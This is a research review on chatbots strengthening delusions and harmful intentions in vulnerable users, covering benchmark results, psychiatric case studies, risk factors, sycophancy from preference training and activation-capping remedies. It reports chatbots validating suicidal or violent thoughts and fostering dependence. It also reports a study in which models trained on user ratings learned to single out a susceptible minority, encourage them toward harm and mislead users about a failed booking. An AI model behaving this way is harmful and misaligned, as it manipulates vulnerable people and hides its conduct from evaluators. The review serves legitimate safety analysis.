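| Discourages self-harm | 28.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Facilitates self-harm | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
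| Discourages violence | 19.1 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Facilitates violence | 14.6 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 14.9 |

The researchers chose these passages because the original replies showed the behaviour, so the very large improvement since then partly reflects that selection. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it ascribed grand significance in only 45.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4 is still much better than that, while Grok 4.20 is no better.

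The low figures for discouraging harm are also weaker evidence against the chatbots than they seem, because the researchers scored every reply in a passage where the user had at some point expressed a wish to harm themselves or someone else. A chatbot that objected clearly once and then discussed the user's reasons would get a low score.

All 18 model configurations in the test discouraged self-harm more often than violence, as the original chatbots had in Moore and colleagues' analysis. Perhaps developers have put more work into responses about suicide, where there are established guidelines and a helpline to recommend. The violent messages may also have been stranger and easier to take for fiction. The passages about violence came from only four users, so the gap could partly reflect how those people wrote.

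GPT-5.4 behaved worse when it had a longer conversation history. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the proportion of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of having more bad examples to imitate. After this adjustment, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-building by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on how often the model facilitated harm.

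This is firmer evidence about length than Moore and colleagues could provide, because the researchers added the earlier messages themselves. The model's failure to object therefore can't be what made the conversation long. But only some conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, and those may have been worse to begin with.

The replay is also limited because the user's next message always answers the original chatbot. A newer model is tested partway through a conversation that has already gone wrong, and that might not have done so with the newer model from the start. *DelusionEval* is therefore a good test of whether a model can recover a bad conversation but a poor test of whether it would start one.

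### Failures that appear late

Several tests of still newer models suggest that a chatbot's first reply doesn't reliably predict later ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 26 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Part of it uses 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening turn, so a test of opening replies alone would have missed them all. The researchers selected the conversations for this pattern, so the sample doesn't show how common late violations are.

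*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. In the paper's excerpts from one run, the first replies from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk and contained no red flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a red flag in turn 11, when it assured her that she was not being dramatic, and Grok 4.3 showed one in turn 20. The excerpts come from different points in the conversations, so they can't be used to rank the four chatbots.

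The Grok reply both gave the girl crisis lines and validated her suicidal thoughts. Both sides in the Raine case could have cited such a reply, one as a referral and the other as encouragement. The paper argues that tests should measure whether a reply enables harm rather than whether it is warm, because a warm reply can deepen dependence and make suicidal thoughts seem normal.

A test that scores every reply can still miss a harmful pattern across the conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows a person becoming psychotic. Telling someone once that they have been patient is harmless, but repeating it after each new grievance could suggest that it is time to stop being patient.

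It is also hard to tell which part of a difficult conversation a model is responding to. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated users who become distressed in three different ways over 16 turns, each with a delusional and a non-delusional version. Comparing the two versions could show whether a chatbot handles a user's distress well only when no delusion comes with it. A similar pair of users, one with a true grievance and one with a false one, would be useful for studying revenge.

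### Five recurring patterns

Five ways of replying recur in these conversations. The table illustrates each using the example of the man whose brother humiliated him at dinner. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. No study has directly shown that any of the five strengthens an intention to do harm, so the fourth column gives the closest available evidence.

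| Pattern | Invented example | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that it could strengthen an intention | Suggestion in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer paraphrase | "Part of me might want to hurt him" becomes "You want to hurt him" | Moderate | Moderate, from experiments on other topics | Only as part of a question |
| Special mission | "You're the one who has to stop him" | Strong | Weak | Only as part of a question |
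| Exclusive bond | "I understand you better than your family does" | Strong | Weak | No, but it builds trust |
| Dismissed counter-evidence | "He only apologised to look good" | Moderate | Weak | Partly |
| Offered next step | "Shall we plan what you'll do on Saturday?" | Weak | Weak | No, compliance at most |

The clearest case of suggestion in the strict sense is a leading question, such as asking the man what he wants his brother to understand "when you hurt him". Neither Moore and colleagues' 28 codes nor the 13 mental health ratings that Weilnhammer and colleagues analysed cover leading questions, and nobody knows how often chatbots ask them in conversations like these.

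Moore and colleagues didn't count firmer paraphrases, for a different reason. Their code for summaries of what the user said excluded any that added new content or went significantly further than the user had, so the 36.3% in their results refers to fairly faithful summaries. They did notice while reading that chatbots commonly rephrased and extrapolated from a user's statement, then told the user that it had grand implications.

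*DelusionEval* includes some examples from newer models. One user wrote a short line demanding a man's blood in return for the chatbot's. A Grok model answered that this was "Not metaphor. Not poetry", but a literal demand. Another user set a date by which they would give up their purpose in life if someone did not come, and the reply called the date "written in stone". Both messages left room for doubt about what the user meant, and the replies removed it. The researchers used a program to select examples that scored highly for the behaviour, so typical paraphrases are surely milder.

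This pattern has the best evidence of an effect, from the experiments that altered people's own reports of their symptoms or political views. Those experiments did not involve chatbots or harmful intentions, but they tested almost exactly this step. The evidence for the other patterns is less direct.

Chatbots do tell users that they have a special mission. The automated count may be too high, but *DelusionEval* reports 50 passages, identified by hand and from 11 users, in which a chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Most such remarks have nothing to do with harm, but they become dangerous when the mission involves enemies. In one of the 19 logs, the chatbot persuaded a user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". Someone who believes this has a reason to act in self-defence. A user can also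 have a mission before talking to the chatbot, as Chail did.

An exclusive bond works more indirectly. Moore and colleagues counted it only when the chatbot compared itself with other people, as in a promise to keep telling the user the truth "even if no one else listens". ChatGPT's alleged offer to be the first place where someone saw Adam Raine would be a similar case. Such a message gives the user more reason to trust the chatbot, which is one of the three conditions for accepting a suggestion, and less reason to consult anyone who might disagree, without suggesting anything about harm. In the simulated conversations, concern rose early when users sought this kind of dependence, though there the user asked for it.

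Dismissing counter-evidence seems to be the rarest of the four patterns that researchers have counted or looked for, and it is the hardest to code. The raters hardly agreed on which messages qualified. *DelusionEval* still reports 49 passages containing it. One user in the logs presented articles and the opinions of people they knew, all casting doubt on the chatbot's sentience, and the chatbot explained them away.

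Only this pattern, in which the chatbot rejects a doubt the user has raised, resembles the critical feedback on the Gudjonsson scales. If the man mentioned that his brother had apologised, then dropped the point after the chatbot called the apology fake, he would have changed his answer under mild pressure, much like the changes that the scales count as Shift. He might also have been persuaded or lost interest in arguing.

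Of these patterns, a chatbot's offer of a next step has the weakest evidence linking it to escalation. Neither of the two large studies counted offers, and Yamamoto's experiment showed only that hints kept people asking questions. An offer can also lead away from harm. When a user ordered GPT-5.4 Nano to say whether a named woman must die, it answered no, asked what was going on, and offered to help the user think through lawful, non-violent steps. An automated test that penalised every offer would also mark down replies like this one.

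## Which users are most at risk?

The risk is best documented in people with psychosis or mania, including those in the early stages. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood. But most of this evidence concerns delusions, and researchers have hardly studied which users become more determined to hurt themselves or someone else.

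The table rates nine possible risk factors by how well evidence from real users supports them. The ratings are judgements, and a weak rating means there is little good evidence, not that the factor is harmless.

| Possible risk factor | Evidence from real users | Rating | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Hospital records, a survey, case reports | Moderate | The illness may have worsened anyway |
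| Depression or suicidal thoughts | Large surveys, one study over time, hospital records | Moderate for heavier use, weak for harm | Depressed people may seek out chatbots |
| Heavy use | Surveys, case reports | Weak | It may be a symptom |
| Belief that the chatbot is a person | A survey, chat logs, case reports | Weak | Calling it a friend isn't the same belief |
| Youth | A national survey, case reports | Weak | Being exposed to more isn't being more affected |
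| Sleep loss | Case reports | Weak | Mania itself causes sleeplessness |
| Isolation | Surveys, case reports | Weak | Lonely people may seek company |
| Insecure attachment | Surveys | Weak | It may lead to heavier use without harm |
| Autism | A few case reports | Very weak | There is no comparison group |

### Searching hospital records

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a Danish study of psychiatric records by Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues. They searched the records of 53,974 patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them.

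The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 6, and an eating disorder for 5. The researchers counted asking a chatbot about suicide methods as harm, so some of the six may have sought practical help without the chatbot strengthening their intention. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the study can't show how common harm or benefit is.

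In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and compared them in three groups. For 28 people, the notes indicated that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

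Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors question new patients more thoroughly and so hear more about their chatbot use.

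People having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 users, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Sixteen had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of those in a first episode must have had an earlier stay for another reason. Five of the 28 had previously attempted suicide, compared with 7 of the 17 neutral users, but the difference was not significant.

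The researchers also classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning it had worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. They called it a "catalyst" in only three, where it had brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy. So chatbots seem to worsen existing symptoms more often than they cause new ones, at least for psychosis. But the raters worked from clinicians' notes and didn't have the conversations themselves.

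### Patients with new delusions

Case reports cover far fewer people in much more detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no previous psychosis. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function, but this evidently did not protect her. She began using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" and became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself.

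ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. Later it told her she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions went away with treatment but returned three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted a prescribed stimulant and lost sleep while travelling.

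By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This weakens the case that the chatbot caused her first episode, since sleep loss and stimulants preceded both episodes. Pierre and colleagues read the earlier chat logs and still concluded that the chatbot had helped her first delusions form.

A Danish man in his twenties had fewer obvious risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs, and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. His smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. But he was under strain because he was finishing a master's thesis while both parents and another relative were seriously ill.

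One man uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT for a psychological assessment, and the result made him feel that the chatbot knew him. Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT told him this was true and urged him to keep his thoughts from people who didn't understand him. His family eventually took him to hospital with mania, and he went on using ChatGPT there. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

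His psychiatrists, who published the case in August 2026, agree with him that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. If they are right, a person can be at risk without being isolated, short of sleep or previously ill. But mania often first appears in early adulthood anyway, and one case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Neither he nor the American woman is known to have planned to hurt anyone, although he became aggressive while ill.

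### Sleep, autism and a single confidant

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 publications in which sleep problems, drug use, earlier psychiatric illness and long sessions with AI came up repeatedly. The paper sometimes calls these publications "cases", but they include reviews and opinion articles, so 35 is not a count of patients.

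Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret, because it can contribute to mania, be a symptom of it, or result from chatting all night. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions after a week of total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. She also had a slight fever and fluctuating confusion, which can have a physical cause, and her doctors ran extensive tests.

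The evidence on autism is little more than a handful of individual cases. Abesadze and colleagues list a report on three autistic people, aged 14, 17 and 30, whose outcomes included mania, self-harm and a suicide. The judge in the Windsor Castle case thought it reasonable to conclude that Jaswant Singh Chail was autistic too. To tell whether autism raises the risk, we would also need to know how many autistic people use chatbots safely. Intense attachment to the chatbot and withdrawal from other people may matter more than the diagnosis.

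Another patient on their list, a 19-year-old man with psychosis, spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot reinforced his fear of medication, and he stopped taking it. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him reconnect with people. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell from this case how much isolation contributed.

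### Who uses chatbots most heavily?

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. The survey measured psychosis risk with 21 questions about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. A high score means a clinician should assess the person further, not that the person is becoming psychotic. The table compares the 605 AI users who scored low with the 241 who scored high.

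| Answer | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Saw AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 3.1% | 17.0% |

People at higher risk came back more often, but their sessions were not significantly longer. The belief in the last row is the most relevant to harmful intentions, because it can make violence seem like self-defence. Part of the difference surely arises because suspicious people would tend to agree with the questions in both questionnaires. The survey also didn't record what the chatbots wrote.

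A user can see a chatbot as a friend without believing that it is a person. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that people who find AI more human-like and empathic tend to be more attached to it and to have more trouble controlling their use. Pierre and colleagues suspect that it may also be dangerous to believe the chatbot is a superhuman intelligence. They cite research in which people's trust in a language model depended on how intelligent they thought it was, rather than how human. If so, a user could know that the chatbot isn't a person and still accept what it implies.

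Depression is also modestly associated with heavier use. In a survey of 20,847 US adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. For example, if 20% of the comparison group were depressed, about 25% of daily users would be.

Young people with difficult relationships are among the heaviest chatbot users. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 that classed 9% of the AI users as "emotionally entangled superusers". The heaviest users included people who had been bullied, felt put down by their parents or experienced violence at home. Nagata and colleagues also cite studies linking problematic use to loneliness and insecure attachment. But in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, people with weaker social ties were not affected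 more than others. Isolation may therefore lead people to use chatbots more without making them more easily influenced by each reply.

### What 3,466 teenagers reported

Nagata and colleagues also cite a survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17, writing that 14.7% reported a chatbot encouraging them to harm themselves and 13.0% reported one encouraging suicidal thoughts. These figures come from a paper by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin in the *Journal of Adolescence*. Its abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reprints, gives the same percentages but describes these teenagers as "exposed to self-harm and suicidal messages".

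A teenager could truthfully report being exposed to such a message after reading a story about self-harm, or even a reply that urged them not to do it. The abstract uses "encouraged" for a different result, the 18.7% whom a chatbot had encouraged to act unethically or illegally. But it also lists "promotion of self-harm or violence" among the survey's topics, and Florida Atlantic University's own account, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, mentions encouragement. The abstract doesn't give the wording of the questions, so "exposed to" is the safer description.

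It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to all the teenagers or only to the 60.2% who had used a chatbot. The university's account says both that nearly half of users reported at least one harm and that 47.1% of the teenagers surveyed did. But 47.1% of all the teenagers would be 78% of the users, which seems too high. If the percentages refer to users, about 300 teenagers, or 9% of everyone surveyed, reported messages about self-harm.

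The survey is good evidence that many teenagers remember disturbing messages from chatbots. It can't establish what the teenagers had typed beforehand, whether they already had thoughts of self-harm, or whether the messages strengthened those thoughts. Some teenagers also give joke answers to surveys, which can noticeably inflate the figures for uncommon experiences.

Thirteen-year-olds reported most harms more often than older teenagers did. They may use less protected products, provoke chatbots more, or interpret the questions differently. Boys and heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm, which the researchers found counterintuitive because earlier studies had found higher online risks among LGBTQ+ youth. None of these comparisons shows that a given message affects younger teenagers more strongly. Abesadze and colleagues cite a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents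 were overrepresented among the most severe outcomes, but journalists may be more likely to report a child's death than an adult's.

### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania?

Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At 700 million weekly users, that would be about 490,000 people. OpenAI estimated that roughly twice as many had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice.

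The estimate depends on recognising a rare condition from what people type. With a true rate of 0.07%, even if a method caught every real case and wrongly flagged only one in every thousand other users, most of the people it flagged would not have the condition. A real method might also mistake someone writing a novel about a prophet for a person with mania, or miss someone who hides a delusion well.

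OpenAI's figure and the one from Bergson and colleagues measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure, 0.013% of mental health patients, "converges" with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had contributed. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes only patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot had made their psychosis worse. Neither figure measures how many users come to intend harm because of a chatbot.

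### Do people get worse because they use chatbots, or use them because they are getting worse?

Someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, avoid friends and have more to say late at night, when few people are awake. Their chatbot use would then rise before a crisis even if the replies had no effect.

Nagata and colleagues review a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. The teenagers seemed to turn to AI to escape their feelings and to find social contact. The RAND survey *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) similarly found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice, according to The Washington Times (2026).

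Much of the link between distress and heavy chatbot use probably arises because distressed people seek out chatbots. But the replies could still do harm. The Chinese study measured average changes, which could hide serious harm to a few people. And if people use a chatbot more as they get worse, they also receive more replies that could amplify their thoughts, so distress and chatbot use can each increase the other.

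A third factor may also cause both the illness and the heavy chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man whose psychosis followed drug use. His doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

Heavy chatbot use can be a useful warning sign even if it is only a symptom. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may precede a crisis. A relative who noticed these changes would have good reason to ask what was wrong, even without knowing which came first. The order matters more when deciding what to do next, because taking the chatbot away would treat a cause if heavy use led to the other problems, but could remove a source of company if it followed them.

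### The missing study of suggestibility

No study appears to have given chatbot users a suggestibility or compliance scale and checked whether high scorers were more likely to escalate. The closest studies measured related traits. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) completed a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, but only after their conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured people's personalities before a manipulative conversation and their beliefs before and after it. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) included a gullibility scale with statements such as "My friends think I'm easily fooled".

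People who are easily fooled may not know it, so the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale would be a better measure than these questionnaires. Researchers could give many people the online version that Hein and colleagues tested, along with the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale.

The missing study would recruit adults who use chatbots and have recently been distressed. At the start, they would complete both scales and answer questions about depression, psychosis, sleep, loneliness and any thoughts of harming themselves or others. For three months, they would share their chat logs and answer weekly questions, outside the chatbot, about how strong those thoughts were and whether they meant to act on them. Clinicians would have to follow the answers closely and step in when someone was in danger. If worsening thoughts or intentions led clinicians to step in, the researchers would still count that as escalation,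 even if the help worked. Leaving those cases out would make escalation look rarer than it was.

If interrogative suggestibility explains escalation, people with high Yield scores should become more determined than others after leading questions, but not after plain praise. Shift scores should predict little, because an agreeing chatbot rarely criticises anyone's answers. People with high compliance scores might agree with the chatbot during the conversation without reporting any change when asked each week. If people with high Yield scores got worse just as much in weeks when they hardly used a chatbot, suggestibility would indicate general vulnerability rather than explain the chatbot's influence.

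To address reverse causation, the researchers could randomly give half the participants a chatbot designed not to ask leading questions or restate what users say more firmly than they said it. Whether a participant got this chatbot would then not depend on how ill they were becoming.

The study would have to be large. Suppose intentions grew stronger in 8% of the most suggestible third of participants and 4% of the least suggestible third. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 550 people in each third, or 1,650 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing whether the safer chatbot helped suggestible people more than others would require considerably more people.

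## Can training make a chatbot less likely to escalate?

A developer can change how its chatbot replies to users who are ill, lonely or short of sleep, even though it can't control whether they are. Training is also a large part of why chatbots agree so readily, so a developer who wants less agreement has to counteract an effect of its own training methods.

### How approval turns into agreement

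To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers show people many pairs of replies and ask which reply in each pair is better. One pair might respond to the woman who blames a former friend for the loss of her job. In reply A, the chatbot tells her that her anger makes sense after such a betrayal. In reply B, it says that losing the job must have hurt and asks how she knows that he lied.

They then train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between the scores determines the predicted chance that someone will prefer A:

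P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is about 0.41.

Finally, developers tune the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each adjustment makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from how the chatbot wrote before. In the standard version of the method, perfect tuning would multiply the odds of reply A over reply B by e^((a − b)/β), where a and b are the replies' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds rise about 58-fold. A chatbot that had used the two replies equally often would now use A 98% of the time, even though 40% of people preferred B.

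Real training never works this perfectly, and companies combine several kinds of reward, but a mild preference among raters can still become a near-constant behavior in a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that this preference exists. Raters also judge a reply as soon as they read it, before anyone knows what the user will do next.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

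OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't conclude from this episode that the ratings alone were responsible.

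OpenAI's checks did not stop it from releasing the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to get.

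OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future updates and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

The earlier version was less sycophantic, but not necessarily safe. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so the replies in his parents' complaint must have come from earlier versions.

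### Models that learned whom to encourage

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about training on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as using drugs or committing violence, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported them. The model had ordinary safety training and at first almost always replied well. After a few rounds of collecting ratings and retraining, it was encouraging the users.

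These simulated users already had a harmful desire, so the chatbot was learning to validate a plan rather than originate one. It seems unlikely that all real users would reward such replies, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice and left only a small minority who rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

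In the main experiment, some users were explicitly described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to single out the minority when the researchers removed those labels, so it could apparently use other differences between the two groups.

An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour. After training with the 2% minority, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

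The obvious remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. The researchers also used a second model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but some models still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. In another setting, where a booking tool had failed, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

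No real people took part, and the therapy conversations were only one reply long. The GPT-4o update later gave some real-world evidence that training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic. But OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, so the targeting of susceptible users has still been shown only in simulations.

### What happens when developers train for warmth?

Training a chatbot to sound kind could make it sycophantic even if the developer leaves out users' ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a model rewrite chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common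 misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the topic. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate on average. The figures come from the *Nature* version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

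| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. These are larger than most of the averages here, so they presumably describe the worse conditions.

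Retraining alone did not cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, brief and unemotional) and trained three of the models on them, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

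In the Cheng experiments, a warm tone made no significant difference to how far a reply swayed people. Any harm from warmth may therefore come from changes in what the chatbot tells them. The woman in the example states a possibly false belief about her friend, and a warm model would be more likely to accept it. The extra effect of sadness might not apply to her, though, because expressions of anger made no significant difference.

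All of the test questions had correct answers, so the results concern beliefs, not plans. After warmth training, the models were about as likely as before to refuse harmful requests. A warm chatbot might therefore refuse to help the woman hurt her friend but still agree with the beliefs that made her want to.

### Rewarding something other than approval

One remedy is to have clinicians decide what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations says more than 170 clinicians helped improve ChatGPT, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's own. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from different models and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation. The whole improvement can't be attributed to the clinicians' work, because GPT-5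 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

Another remedy is to score whole conversations instead of single replies. A reply that seems kind on its own may look worse to someone who sees that it is the tenth such reply to the same grievance. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

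But rewarding a chatbot for longer-term results helps only if the score measures something better than the user's approval. In one of their settings, Williams and colleagues let a simulated user act on the chatbot's advice and then rate the rest of the conversation. The users enjoyed the harmful act, so the chatbot learned to play down its dangers and more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the models much more harmful, but the researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A safer score would come from a clinician who had read the whole conversation, or from how the user was doing a week later, but either would cost far more to collect than a thumbs-up.

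Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described similar work in a post on users' well-being. In automated tests, its models from late 2025 scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1.

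The same models did badly when Anthropic had them take over real conversations that had already gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. So training had made these models much less likely to start flattering a user, but not good at stopping flattery that was already under way. A chatbot would need to be able to do that if it joined a conversation halfway through, perhaps because the company had replaced an older model.

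### Holding a model's character steady

Developers can also change what a trained model writes by adjusting its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it is working on, as it writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Assistant Axis* to keep a model close to the helpful character its developers had trained.

Researchers had three open models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each character. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The result is a direction in activation space, called the Assistant Axis, which they can use to measure how closely a reply resembles the model's usual character.

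The researchers next ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted out of it when users talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned the models about their own consciousness. Messages in which users confessed vulnerability were among those that led to the most drift.

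The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the chatbot's next reply fell on the axis. This need not conflict with Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages influence it most, because the user's latest message partly reflects what the chatbot has already written, and a model can keep endorsing a delusion whatever character it seems to be playing.

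When Lu and colleagues gave models a character to play and then asked them a harmful question, models that had drifted further from their usual assistant character were more likely to give a harmful answer (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The direction of the drift also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two characters are about equally far from the assistant.

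To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a technique they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reply's current position along it and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 12, the formula changes nothing. If the position is 4, it adds 6 units in the direction of the assistant. The model can therefore write freely until it strays too far.

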